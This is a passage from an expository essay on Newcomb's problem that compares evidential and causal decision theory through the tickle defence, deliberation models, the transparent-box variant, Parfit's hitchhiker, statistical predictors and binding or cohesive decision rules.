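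It also doesn't always make EDT and CDT agree. In an example from Skyrms, a "nice demon" has predicted which of two acts the agent will choose and rewards her if the prediction is right, with 1 unit of utility for the first act and 2 for the second. She is certain that the prediction is right, and she is 90% sure that she will choose the first act. The acts have expected utilities of 1 and 2 under EDT, which recommends the second, and 0.9 and 0.2 under CDT, which recommends the first. Both acts are ratifiable, because she would have no reason to switch after deciding on either.

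Thinking longer need not remove the conflict. Skyrms requires deliberation to be coherent, which means that nobody can exploit the agent's changing probabilities by offering her bets that she considers fair but that together are bound to lose her money. If she gives a wrong prediction probability zero and later raises it, a bettor can first get from her for free a bet that pays if the prediction is wrong, then sell it back to her at a positive price. She must therefore keep trusting the predictor completely, so EDT's values stay at 1 and 2 while she is undecided. If she ends up certain of the first act, CDT's values are 1 and 0. Skyrms concludes that no coherent process in which these conditional probabilities change continuously can make the two theories' values agree in the end from every starting point. His proof assumes that the agent considers the predictor infallible. Nozick's player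 does not, so the proof leaves open whether deliberation can make the values agree in Newcomb's problem.

### Changing your mind while you deliberate

Eells's defence requires the player to know her beliefs and desires, but these can change as she thinks. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) describes one version of his argument, in which an agent calculates how desirable each act is, leans toward one, and then recalculates to account for that leaning. Skyrms had modelled this idea mathematically in the early 1980s. In his model, the probability p that the player currently assigns to taking both boxes rises while two-boxing has the higher expected value by EDT's formula, falls while one-boxing does, and stays constant when the two are equal.

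The outcome depends on how deliberation affects the gap between P(full | one-boxing) and P(full | two-boxing). With the usual payoffs, EDT favors one-boxing whenever the gap is more than 0.001. If the gap stays the same during deliberation, a player who starts with a gap of 0.8 moves steadily toward one-boxing.

That leaves out Eells's idea that she learns about herself as she deliberates. Skyrms represented it by letting the gap shrink to zero as p approaches 0 or 1, so that her act gives no further evidence once she is sure what she will do. Suppose the gap is 3.2 × p × (1 − p), which makes it 0.8 when she is evenly undecided. One-boxing is better at first, so p falls and the gap shrinks. When p reaches about 0.0003, the gap is 0.001 and the two acts are equally good. If p falls any lower, two-boxing is better, so p rises again. She therefore ends up almost sure that she will take one box,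 but not certain. She becomes certain of two-boxing only if she starts out more than 99.9% sure of it.

This was a setback for the tickle defence, because the player never reaches the settled state in which EDT and CDT agree, and her act remains evidence about the box. Eells answered with a model in which the agent feels some urgency to act and so avoids getting stuck in indecision. Huttegger objects that this is no longer EDT, because the result depends on whether the agent likes to hurry or to delay. He also finds it unclear why urgency should favour two boxes over one.

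### Huttegger's reconciliation

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's rule for p but changes the rule for the gap. He thinks Skyrms was wrong to treat the end of deliberation as certainty about one act, since an agent can finish thinking and still be undecided. Under his rule, the gap closes as the player learns more about her own attitudes, regardless of p. The higher of the two conditional probabilities falls, the lower one rises, and once they meet they stay equal.

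If the gap again starts at 0.8 and each stage of deliberation halves it, the gap is still about 0.0016 after nine stages, and one-boxing is better. After ten stages it is about 0.0008, and two-boxing is better. From then on p rises toward 1. In Skyrms's model, the player stops as soon as the two acts are equally good. Huttegger sees no reason for her to stop there, because her act is still evidence about the box and she may have more to learn. Her indecision is also fragile, because if the gap narrows slightly more, two-boxing becomes better and p starts moving again.

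He proves that every model of this general kind ends in two-boxing, whatever the exact speeds, for any starting beliefs that leave both acts possible. In the simplest version, where the two conditional probabilities always add up to 1, the player ends up assigning a probability of one half to the opaque box being full. This is an odd belief for a convinced two-boxer to hold about a good predictor, but it results from the simplification. If the two probabilities can vary separately, she can instead end up certain that the opaque box is empty.

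The result rests on several assumptions:

- The player has access to her own beliefs and desires, though not necessarily in a form that she can put into words.
- Her choice depends only on those attitudes and on a decision rule that she accepts.
- Deliberation keeps producing information about them until her act is no longer evidence about the box.
- Her probabilities change smoothly, and a correlation that has disappeared does not return.

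The argument depends mostly on the third assumption. Once the gap is gone, EDT and CDT use the same probabilities, and two-boxing is $1,000 better. Huttegger notes that the gap only has to narrow enough for p to reverse direction. With the usual payoffs and a starting gap of 0.8, introspection must still remove all but 1/800 of the correlation.

Khan shows that the reconciliation also depends on the problem. In Death in Damascus, Tereza learns that Death is coming for her tomorrow, and she must either stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has already chosen a city by predicting, very reliably, where she will be. Surviving is worth 10 units of utility, dying is worth nothing, and fleeing subtracts 1 unit. EDT recommends staying, since she will probably meet Death either way and staying avoids the 1-unit loss. CDT gives no stable recommendation, because whichever city she settles on, the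 other looks safer. Some defenders of CDT, including Joyce, think her deliberation should end in a mixture, with a probability of fleeing slightly below one half.

This case differs from Newcomb's problem because of its payoffs. In Newcomb's problem, a player is indifferent when the difference between her two conditional probabilities is 0.001, so any process that closes the gap must pass that point. Tereza is indifferent when the probability that Death is in Aleppo if she stays and the probability that Death is there if she flees add up to 0.9. She can close the gap between them without changing their sum. If they start at 0.01 and 0.99 and she moves both equally toward their average, the sum remains 1 throughout and she becomes certain that she will stay. To reach the mixture that Joyce recommends, her deliberation would have to follow one particular path at just the right speed. Khan thinks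 this is implausible and concludes that the approach needs more work before it can reconcile the two theories in general.

### What the predictor may know

An evidentialist can reply that the predictor in Newcomb's problem may use evidence that the player cannot discover by introspection. The player in the earlier example is certain that she is the one-boxing type, but the predictor might also detect faint signs that she is about to act out of character. Suppose it fills the opaque box for 95% of players of her type who take one box, but for only 90% of those who take both. Even though she knows her type, one-boxing then has an expected value of $950,000 and two-boxing $901,000. A difference of just over a tenth of a percentage point between the two rates would be enough to favor one-boxing. Her type no longer screens off her act from the prediction, because the predictor has also used other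 evidence about what she will do.

This reply separates Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion. A gene that makes people smoke probably works through a craving they can feel, whereas a brain scan or a large file of past decisions could reveal patterns the player doesn't know about. Ahmed discusses the tickle defence in a chapter on realistic cases in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), a defence of EDT. An evidentialist can accept the tickle defence in the smoking lesion case, and smoke, without accepting that it applies to a predictor with better information than the player has.

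Huttegger concedes that if the player believes the predictor knows more than she does about how she makes decisions, her act may still be evidence about what the box contains even after she deliberates. She may then end up taking only one box. He does not consider this belief irrational. But he says such a player does not regard herself as acting with integrity, by which he means choosing purely on the basis of her beliefs, her desires and a rule she endorses. Part of what determines her choice is hidden from her, and she has to observe herself partly as an outsider would.

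This does not seem to be a problem for one-boxers. Most people don't fully know themselves, and this need not be a failure of integrity, as Hoang's example of a firm that hires auditors to find out how it makes decisions illustrates. Huttegger admits that a follower of CDT in the same position also has hidden influences on her choice, so the problem is not unique to EDT. And if, as Neal requires, the player must believe throughout her deliberation that the prediction is probably correct whichever act she performs, then deliberation can never close the gap in her self-knowledge. A player who closes it no longer faces Newcomb's problem on Neal's terms. The tickle defence does establish that EDT's case for one-boxing requires a player who doesn't fully know herself.

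### Can you assign probabilities to your own acts?

All of these calculations give the player a probability for her own choice. Isaac Levi denied that she can have one while she is deliberating, because she can't treat an act as open to her and also predict whether she will do it. In his phrase, deliberation crowds out prediction. He thought this mistake affected Newcomb's problem itself and the theories built to deal with it, including Jeffrey's EDT and Joyce's CDT. In the 1970s, Wolfgang Spohn, who later argued for one-boxing on causal grounds, had already opposed assigning probabilities to one's own acts.

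Bets show why such probabilities are peculiar. A common way to measure someone's probability for an event is to find the odds at which she will bet on it. Suppose a follower of CDT is sure she will take both boxes, and someone offers her a free ticket that pays $2,000 if she takes only one. One-boxing is now $1,000 better for her, so she takes one box. The bet has changed the probability it was supposed to measure. Joyce compares this to a thermometer that warms or cools the liquid it is placed in. His conclusion is more limited than Levi's: the difficulty affects the use of bets as a measure, but a deliberator can still have beliefs about what she will do. An agent who regards herself as free also doesn't have to match those beliefs to her past record, because making a decision gives her new evidence about her act.

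If Levi is right, that is a bigger problem for the argument from types than for CDT. CDT needs only the plain probability that the box is full, whereas EDT uses P(full | one-boxing), which by the usual definition requires dividing by P(one-boxing). A one-boxer might take the conditional probability from the predictor's record and treat it as basic. That would save EDT's formula but not the argument from types, because in the two-type model, a prior of 0.5 for each type and a 90% fit between type and act already imply a probability of 0.5 for one-boxing. A player who refuses to assign that probability must also give up one of those two assumptions, and she needs both to calculate what her act reveals about her type.

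Others accept the probabilities but deny that a free choice can be evidence about the past, so the dispute is over what a genuine choice requires. Frank Ramsey held in the 1920s that our present decisions are, for us, irrelevant to any past event, although other people may treat them as signs of one. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour later put a similar idea in terms of causal graphs. The BSPS's *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* explains that, on their account, an agent who intervenes makes herself act by means that none of the other factors under consideration cause. If the player regards her choice as an intervention, it is not evidence about her type, and she should take both boxes. If she regards it as one more product of her type, it is evidence in the usual way.

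Suppose that the player may have probabilities for her acts after all. There is still a difficulty if one of them is zero. When she is certain that she won't take one box, P(one-boxing) and P(full and one-boxing) are both zero, and

P(full | one-boxing) = 0 / 0,

which has no value. EDT then can't tell her what one-boxing is worth, or whether she was right to reject it. CDT still can, because it never divides by the probability of the act.

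One could instead take the limit of the values as P(one-boxing) approaches zero. Huttegger does something similar when his model reaches an act of probability zero. But the limit depends on how the other probabilities change as P(one-boxing) falls. In the two-type model, if a player becomes sure of two-boxing because she becomes sure that she is the two-boxing type, the gap disappears. If she becomes sure for a reason unrelated to her type, the gap may still be large. If she stops just short of certainty, every conditional probability is defined, but her act may still be evidence about the box, as Skyrms observes. Jeffrey's hope that EDT and CDT would agree at the moment of choice therefore depends on a particular account of how she reached certainty or came close to it.

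Self-knowledge can bring about this situation before she deliberates. Skyrms considers an agent who knows that she will gather some information, update on it and then choose the act that CDT recommends. She also knows which act she would choose for each thing she might learn. If several findings would lead her to the same act, that act is best given each of them, and so it is best given that one of them occurs. Learning that she will perform the act is equivalent to learning that one of those findings occurs. Any act she might perform must therefore be ratifiable, meaning that it is best given that she will perform it. Only two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, so she must give one-boxing a probability of zero from the start. The value EDT assigns to one-boxing is then undefined for her, so EDT cannot disagree with CDT about it.

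## Why does seeing the contents of the box change the answer?

A player who is certain of her own type may learn nothing about the box from her act, in which case EDT and CDT recommend the same choice. Letting her look inside the box has the same effect, even if she knows nothing about her type. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, she sees into both boxes before she chooses, and EDT and CDT both imply that she should take both boxes, whatever they contain. But if she could fix a plan before the predictor made its prediction, both theories imply that she should plan to leave the $1,000 behind whenever the other box is full.

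### What the predictor predicts

Since neither box is opaque now, call the one that may hold the million the large box. One-boxing means taking only that box.

The player's act can now depend on what she sees, which makes it harder to say what the predictor predicts. Suppose it fills the large box whenever it expects her to one-box. A player could plan to take both boxes if the large one is full and only the large one if it is empty. She would then do the opposite of whatever the predictor expected. As Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* points out, no predictor could follow this rule for every possible player. A player with the opposite plan would make either prediction come true, so the rule doesn't settle whether her box is full.

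One solution is to forbid contrary plans. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, instead use a conditional prediction, in which the predictor fills the large box if and only if it expects the player to one-box on seeing that box full. Every policy specifies what the player would do on seeing a full box, even if she never sees one. In their causal graph, the prediction depends on the player's policy, and her act depends on the policy and on what she sees. If the prediction depended on the act itself, the graph would contain a loop, because the act already depends on the contents of the box.

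An accuracy of 99% therefore means that, for any policy, the predictor has a 0.99 probability of being right about the player's response to a full box. Once she has seen the box and acted, the prediction may no longer be 99% likely to be correct. For example, if she sees a full box and takes both, the prediction was certainly wrong.

### Why EDT now agrees with CDT

Suppose the large box is full. A follower of EDT calculates the value of each act conditional on that act and on everything she knows, which now includes the contents:

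P(full | one-boxing and seen full) = P(full | two-boxing and seen full) = 1.

If the large box is full, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. If it is empty, the values are $0 and $1,000. CDT gives the same figures as EDT, so both theories recommend two-boxing whatever she sees. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) say the theories agree because both condition on the full box before comparing the acts.

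In the standard problem, the player's act is evidence about the contents of the box. Once she has seen the contents, her act gives her no further evidence about them, so neither doubt about her type nor a better predictor makes a difference. When she knew only her type, a doubt of one in 8,000 about it was enough to restore the case for one-boxing.

The contents of the box are now evidence about the player. If she thought she was equally likely to take one box or both on seeing a full box, seeing it full raises her probability of taking one from 0.5 to 0.99. If she then takes both, she may be surprised, and she will learn that the predictor made a mistake, but she loses no money by it.

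### The four policies

The table shows what each of the player's four policies is worth, before she looks, with a predictor that is 99% accurate.

| If the large box is full | If it is empty | Probability that it is full | Calculation | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | Two-box | 0.99 | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 | $990,010 |
| One-box | One-box | 0.99 | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 | $990,000 |
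| Two-box | Two-box | 0.01 | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Two-box | One-box | 0.01 | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0 | $10,010 |

Followers of EDT and CDT carry out the policy in the third row. The best policy differs from theirs only in the response to a full box. An agent following it still takes the $1,000 when the large box is empty, because the predictor ignores what the agent would do in that case.

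### Paying to be bound

Before the prediction, a follower of either theory can see that her expected payoff is $11,000. MacDermott and colleagues note that she would, if she could, commit to one-boxing if the large box turns out to be full, which raises her expected payoff to $990,010. If each dollar is worth the same to her, she should pay up to $979,010 to make this commitment. Once she sees the million, she would pay up to $1,000 to be released from the commitment.

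A deposit would have the same effect without removing the choice. If she gives a friend $2,000 that she forfeits by taking both boxes when the large one is full, two-boxing will leave her $1,000 worse off than one-boxing, so she will one-box willingly.

Followers of CDT would pay to bind themselves only if doing so could still affect the prediction. A follower of EDT would also pay after the prediction, provided she hasn't looked in the box and the predictor could foresee that she would bind herself, because her decision would then be evidence that the box is full.

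She would even pay not to look. When the box is opaque, she one-boxes and expects $990,000. Suppose someone offers to make the box transparent for free, and the predictor has foreseen the offer and her response to it. If she accepts, she will two-box whatever she sees, so she expects only $11,000. *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2010) discusses a similar oddity in economics, where an agent who expects to abandon her plan may refuse free information if refusing it also limits her later options.

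### Why plans and updated choices normally agree

In most problems a player has no reason to bind herself, because the act that looks best after updating is the one she would have planned. Let f be a policy and f(o) the act it assigns to observation o. Suppose that her policy does not affect how likely each observation is, or how likely each state is given the observation. Suppose also that her payoff depends only on the state and on the act she actually performs. The value of the policy is then

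V(f) = Σ P(o) × [Σ P(s | o) × u(f(o), s)],

where the outer sum runs over observations and the inner one over states. Each act f(o) appears in only one term of the outer sum, so she can find the best policy by maximizing the terms one at a time. The expression in square brackets is the expected utility of the act after updating on o. Multiplying it by P(o), a fixed positive number, can't change which act comes out best. Planning in advance and updating first must therefore give the same answer, apart from ties.

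Suppose a fair coin, instead of a predictor, decides whether to fill the large box. The value of a policy is

V(f) = 0.5 × u(f(full), full) + 0.5 × u(f(empty), empty).

Two-boxing adds $500 to each part, so the best plan is to take both boxes whatever she sees, and she will still want to after looking.

With the predictor, the probability of a full box depends on the policy. Write q for that probability, which is 0.99 if f(full) is one-boxing and 0.01 if it is two-boxing. Then

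V(f) = q × u(f(full), full) + (1 − q) × u(f(empty), empty).

The response to a full box now affects both terms, through q, so the player cannot choose it by looking at the full-box payoff alone. The response to an empty box still affects only one term, so planning and updating agree about that case. The assumption that the policy doesn't affect the probability of each observation is false here.

Describing the states differently does not restore it. If the states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01 under every policy, but the state no longer determines what the player sees. When the predictor is right, a player who would one-box on seeing a full box sees a full box, and a player who would two-box sees an empty one.

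Wei Dai (2009) observes in *Why (and why not) Bayesian Updating?* that dividing by P(A) when updating on A never changes a ranking of acts, because it divides the value of every act by the same number. In transparent Newcomb, however, the divisor is 0.99 for a player who would one-box on seeing a full box and 0.01 for one who would two-box. Before division, the full-box term is worth $990,000 for the one-boxer and $10,010 for the two-boxer. After division, the values are $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, so the order reverses.

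Choosing a policy instead of an act doesn't help if the player first updates on what she sees. Given that the large box is full, any policy that two-boxes in that case is worth $1,001,000, and any policy that one-boxes is worth $1,000,000. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent who wants to act as she would have committed to beforehand must both evaluate policies and stop conditioning on what she sees. Updateless decision theory, which Dai also proposed in 2009, does both.

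The advice can become harder to accept if the predictor instead fills the large box when it expects the player to one-box on seeing that box empty. The best policy is then to take both boxes if the large one is full and only the large one if it is empty, for an expected $990,990. One time in a hundred, a player who follows this policy will find the large box empty and must take only that box, leaving the $1,000 behind.

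### What the consistency theorems assume

Economists call an agent dynamically consistent if the plan she considers best in advance still looks best when the time comes to carry it out. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, describe this property as the main justification for Bayesian updating. An agent who maximizes expected utility is always dynamically consistent if she updates by Bayes' rule. If she adopts new probabilities after each possible piece of evidence, she can be dynamically consistent only if those probabilities follow Bayes' rule.

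In transparent Newcomb, a player who would pay to bind herself updates correctly and still departs from her plan. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that her plan has no influence on what she learns. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) shows where this assumption enters. The paper proves that an agent is dynamically consistent if and only if one can represent her as a Bayesian with some view, perhaps a mistaken one, of how her evidence arises. The evidence comes from an "experiment", which assigns a probability to each signal in each state of the world. Those probabilities don't vary with the agent's plan, but the probability of seeing a full box does.

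Dai uses a related theorem to identify the limits of updating. *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (Ghirardato, 2002) derives expected utility and Bayesian updating together from axioms based on those of the statistician Leonard Savage. Dai singles out the seventh axiom, consequentialism, which is unrelated to the moral theory of that name. It requires that once an agent has learned A, her preferences between two plans depend only on what the plans do where A is true. A player who sees a full box and one-boxes because of what would otherwise have happened violates this axiom.

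Dai gives two cases in which he thinks an agent should break it. One is counterfactual mugging, in which a payment depends on what the agent would have done had a coin landed the other way. The other is uncertainty about one's location. Suppose two copies of an agent wake in different rooms. One learns that she is in room 1, which rules out her being in room 2. But the other copy is in room 2, and the first may still care what happens to her, so her plan for room 2 can still matter.

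These cases show that consequentialism is a substantial assumption, but not that it is false. Someone who accepts it can reply that the empty box is no longer a possibility for a player who sees a full one, so she has no reason to give up $1,000 for its sake. The theorems show that nobody can have all three of an advance plan that requires one-boxing, preferences that ignore what she has ruled out, and a later choice that always fits the plan, but they don't settle this dispute.

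Plans and later choices can also conflict without a predictor. In an example from Siniscalchi, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are amber and the other 60 are blue or green in unknown proportions. A bettor judges every plan by its worst expected payoff over all possible mixtures. One ball is drawn, and she gets 1 unit if it is green. If it isn't, she is told so and must bet on amber or blue, again for 1 unit. In advance, a plan to bet on blue is worth 2/3, because the 60 blue and green balls would all pay. A plan to bet on amber is worth only 1/3, because there may be no green balls. But once she knows that the ball isn't green, blue could have no chance, while amber has a chance of at least 1/3, so she bets on amber.

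Siniscalchi's sophisticated bettor foresees this switch. If she is offered a safer alternative worth 1/2 at the start, she takes it, because she knows she won't carry out the plan worth 2/3. Hanany and Klibanoff instead let how she updates depend on the plan she made, so that she still bets on blue. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) describes a similar conflict in statistics. A researcher may use a frequentist criterion, one that doesn't start from a prior, to choose a rule before collecting data, and then want to abandon the rule afterwards.

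The bettor's conflict comes from her preferences. Her advance ranking of amber against blue depends on what she gets for green, even though her plan doesn't affect which ball is drawn. A player in transparent Newcomb has precise probabilities and ordinary expected-utility preferences, and her conflict comes from her policy's influence on what she sees. Replacing ambiguity aversion with a single prior would remove the bettor's inconsistency but not the player's.

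### Parfit's hitchhiker

A case from the philosopher Derek Parfit has the same structure. A man is stranded in the desert and will die unless a passing driver takes him to town. The driver wants $1,000, which the man can pay only once they arrive, and nothing will force him to pay. The driver reads faces well and will take him only if she expects him to pay. Suppose he cares only about his survival and his money.

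Once the hitchhiker is in town, he knows he has survived, and paying can no longer help save him. Under both EDT and CDT, he should therefore keep the $1,000. But a driver who can foresee this will leave him in the desert. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares his position in town to that of a player looking at a full box.

The match is exact if his life is worth $1,000,000 to him and the driver is right 99% of the time. A man who would pay can expect 0.99 × $999,000, or $989,010, and a man who would not pay can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000. The corresponding policies in transparent Newcomb are each worth $1,000 more, if the player takes both boxes when the large one is empty. It is better to be a man who would pay as long as the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

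### Would a two-boxer ever see a full box?

If the predictor were perfect, a player who was sure to two-box would always find the large box empty. She would then take the $1,000, as the best policy requires, and end up $999,000 poorer than a player with that policy, without doing anything it forbids. This loss answers the objection that the theories' advice about a full box can't be bad for her because she never gets to use it.

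Bayes' rule also gives no way to update on seeing a full box if the player is certain that she will two-box and that the predictor is never wrong, because she then gives a full box probability zero. If she sees one anyway, she must doubt either the predictor or her belief that she will two-box. Arbital's version gives the predictor some chance of error so that a player can consider two-boxing in front of a full box without reasoning from something she thinks impossible.

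If the predictor has any chance of error, a committed two-boxer can see a full box. This happens to one in a hundred at 99% accuracy and one in 10,000 at 99.99%. At 99.99%, the best policy is worth about $999,900, compared with $1,100 for always taking both. Policies can be compared when the predictor is imperfect, and the comparison is still well defined when it is perfect, because the prediction concerns what the player would do.

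The objection therefore limits what the policy table can prove against two-boxing, though it doesn't show that the problem is incoherent. Even at 99% accuracy, nearly all two-boxers miss the million because of how they would have responded to a full box they never saw. The few who face a full box and take both leave with $1,001,000, which is more than anyone else gets. A defender of two-boxing can accept every figure in the table and still say that it measures the cost of being disposed to take both boxes, not the cost of any choice made in front of them.

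## When does causal decision theory take one box?

CDT recommends two-boxing on the assumption that the player's choice cannot change what is in the opaque box. Whether this assumption holds depends on how the predictor works, which the usual statement of the problem leaves open. The causal case for two-boxing is strongest when the predictor relies on ordinary statistics, but causal reasoning can recommend one-boxing with some other kinds of predictor.

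### A predictor that uses ordinary statistics

Neal argues that Newcomb's problem doesn't require a mysterious being, though some philosophers dismiss it as science fiction. EDT and CDT already disagree when the predictor's accuracy, R, is just above 0.5005, which an ordinary predictor could achieve. Groups of people differ on average in almost everything, so they presumably also differ in how often they take one box. A predictor can sort players by schooling, height, birthplace or brain volume, find out how often people in each category take one box, and predict accordingly.

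In one of Neal's examples, the first category contains 80% of the population, and 5% of its members take one box. The second contains the other 20%, and 55% of its members take one box. If the predictor expected everyone to do what most people in their category do, it would be right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, it has to randomise, always filling the box for people in the second category and filling it with probability 0.139 for each person in the first. Its accuracy is then 0.77, the highest these figures allow. In Neal's other examples, the predictor reaches an accuracy of 0.707 with three categories, and 0.941 when all the one-boxers belong to a category containing a tenth of the population.

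Collecting the figures would take some deceit. People may choose differently in a real game than they say they would in an imaginary one, so the predictor must convince a sample of people that they are really playing and that it has an accuracy it hasn't yet achieved. If their choices don't allow that accuracy, it tries again with a lower figure until the claim is true. Neal thinks this would involve only ordinary difficulties. A little evidence suggests that it could work. Shafir and Tversky's prediction program did not exist, but they found afterwards that a simple rule, applied to participants' earlier answers, would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers. They fitted the rule to the same 40 people, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

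The table shows what players win on average in the example with two categories.

| Category | Share of population | Share who take one box | Chance of a full box | Average for one-boxers | Average for two-boxers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 5% | 13.9% | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Second | 20% | 55% | 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | 100% | 15% | 31% | $770,000 | $231,000 |

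Two-boxers win $1,000 more within each category, because the predictor treats all its members alike, but one-boxers win far more across the whole population, because 73% of them come from the category in which the box is always full. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. For a player who doesn't know her category, taking one box is good news, because it is evidence that she is in the category in which the box is always full. But her category was fixed before she chose, and taking one box won't change it.

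If the player knows both her category and the predictor's rule, a full box is equally likely whichever act she chooses, so EDT also recommends two-boxing and the example is not a Newcomb problem. But if she doesn't know her category, she can know everything else about the method and still expect the prediction to be right with probability 0.77. It is plausible that she wouldn't know her category if the categories depend on brain volume or gene variants.

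Neal also considers players who know their category but not how its members tend to choose. Suppose the predictor's overall accuracy is 0.7. If there are two categories of equal size and the player has the same prior beliefs about both, the probability she assigns to a correct prediction of her own choice is also 0.7. If one category contains 80% of the population, a player with an even prior should assign about 0.72 if she is in the larger category and 0.63 if she is in the smaller. Stronger opinions about the categories can move these probabilities further. In Neal's most extreme example, a member of the smaller category expects the prediction to be right with probability 0.769 if she takes one box, but only 0.287 if she takes both. These still add up to more than 1.001, so EDT recommends one-boxing to her. Neal admits that players' private knowledge might spoil a real experiment, but his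 argument requires only a predictor that we can easily imagine, so that nobody can dismiss a strange answer as a product of the situation's strangeness.

### One prediction for everybody

In Neal's "impersonal" Newcomb problem, the predictor makes the same prediction for every player. It fills all the opaque boxes if most of the population would take one box, and otherwise leaves them all empty.

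Suppose the population is the adults of Toronto. A player learns that the share of one-boxers among them is either 0.8 or 0.2, and she considers the two equally likely. She also regards herself as a typical Torontonian. By Bayes' rule,

P(share is 0.8 | one-boxing) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The box is therefore full with probability 0.8 if she takes one box and 0.2 if she takes both. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000, as with an ordinary predictor that has an accuracy of 0.8. Yet every player's box has the same contents, so each two-boxer gets $1,000 more than each one-boxer. One-boxers expect larger payoffs than two-boxers do only because each player treats her own choice as evidence of what the majority does.

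It is unclear why her choice should match the majority's. She may share genes with other Torontonians or have read the same books, or the climate may affect how they all think. A follower of CDT doesn't need to know the reason, because two-boxing brings $1,000 more under any explanation of this kind.

Neal hopes that this case will connect Newcomb's problem with the smoking lesion, where nearly everyone agrees that the smoker should smoke. An evidentialist can accept that verdict by appealing to the tickle defence, so Neal changes the example. Everyone now wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless, but the lesion tends to make people adopt a decision rule, such as CDT, that lets them smoke. No craving reveals the lesion in advance. Eells dismissed this possibility, but Neal points out that decades of argument over Newcomb's problem have shown that careful people follow different rules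 and that many of them must be mistaken. He thinks you should still smoke.

John Pollock imagines that the predictor reads a gene that also influences your choice, and that you could pay $500 to find out which variant you have. Whatever the result, you would then take both boxes, so Pollock concludes that you should save the $500 and take both boxes now. Ahmed replies that the problem changes once you have the result. Your act is evidence of what is in the box only until then, so different acts can be rational before and after the test.

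His reply is consistent, but it implies that a follower of EDT would pay a large sum to avoid a free test, just as she would pay not to look into the box. Suppose the two variants are equally common and R is 0.8. She values one-boxing without the test at $800,000. If taking the test is no evidence about her gene, she values taking it and then two-boxing at $501,000. The result could not alter her gene or the box's contents, so with a predictor of this kind it is hard to see what she gains by not knowing it.

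### Binding before the prediction

A predictor that looks only at a player's category ignores her plans. But if the predictor will study the player herself, and she learns about the game before it studies her, CDT tells her to bind herself to one-boxing, because binding can still affect the prediction. CDT gives the same advice in the transparent version.

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, regards the advice to commit to one-boxing in advance as uncontroversial but denies that it supports choosing one box. Someone who has bound herself takes one box automatically when the boxes appear, so a rational agent might one-box without ever having rationally decided to. The argument for commitment is still popular. Many of the one-boxers in Schwarz's undergraduate class relied on it, and many of those agreed that it also applied when both boxes were transparent, which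 means they were not reasoning as EDT does.

An agent who first hears of the problem after the predictor has filled the boxes is too late to bind herself to taking one box, but she could have resolved years earlier to take one box in any such game. Schwarz objects that a demon might just as well reward people disposed to take both, and that nobody can say which disposition earns more without knowing which game is more likely.

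Perhaps the inability to bind oneself excuses CDT's poor results. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne took this view of a puzzle called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, a half, then a quarter, then an eighth and so on, and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, and she will lose 10. One more piece never makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so she is better off accepting each piece whatever she does about the rest. She accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could have bound herself to stop after the hundredth piece, she would have had almost the whole apple and stayed in Eden. They conclude that Eve's decision theory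 is sound and that she only lacks the useful ability to bind herself.

Meacham (2009) argues in *Binding and Its Consequences* that Eve's success when she can bind herself does not excuse her failure in the original problem, because being able to bind herself gives her more options and so makes it a different problem. He adds that binding cannot always help a follower of CDT in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor made its prediction before she was born, nothing she does can affect it, so she will take both boxes and probably receive $1,000 even if she can bind herself perfectly.

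Meacham offers a rule that gets the benefits of binding without the ability. The agent performs whatever act she would have bound herself to at the outset. More exactly, let a strategy f assign an act to every decision problem she might face. Its value is

V(f) = Σ P₀(w : f) × u₀(w),

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, and P₀ and u₀ are the probabilities and utilities she began with. In the evidential version, P₀(w : f) is the probability of w given that she follows f. In the causal version, it is the probability that w would come about if she were to follow f. She finds the strategy with the highest value and does what it says about the problem in front of her. Meacham called this committal decision theory in 2009, and later writers call it cohesive.

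The rule can apply to someone who has only just heard of the game, because it does not require her to have made a plan. If the predictor studied her last week, it could have detected a strategy that she had followed all her life. The causal version therefore treats the million as an effect of one-boxing and recommends one box. If the prediction came before her birth, the causal version recommends two boxes, but the evidential version still recommends one.

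One might ask why she should act on her initial probabilities and ignore her current beliefs. Meacham answers that this objection assumes the standard theory, on which a reasonable act maximises expected utility by current beliefs. That is fair, but Meacham's rule likewise assumes a standard that a follower of ordinary CDT rejects. If she knows that her box was filled or left empty last week, she can see that one-boxing will cost her $1,000, and the rule gives her no causal reason to accept the loss. The rule also has awkward results in other cases. It implies that an alcoholic who enjoys the company at her local bar should go there even if she expects to drink, because the best strategy is to go and not drink.

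### A decision that already exists

Wolfgang Spohn had defended two-boxing since the 1970s. Two-boxers often say they win less because the predictor rewards irrationality, and he came to find this answer self-pitying. Spohn (2012) argues in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* that a follower of CDT should take one box because her decision and her act are different events, and only the act has to come after the prediction.

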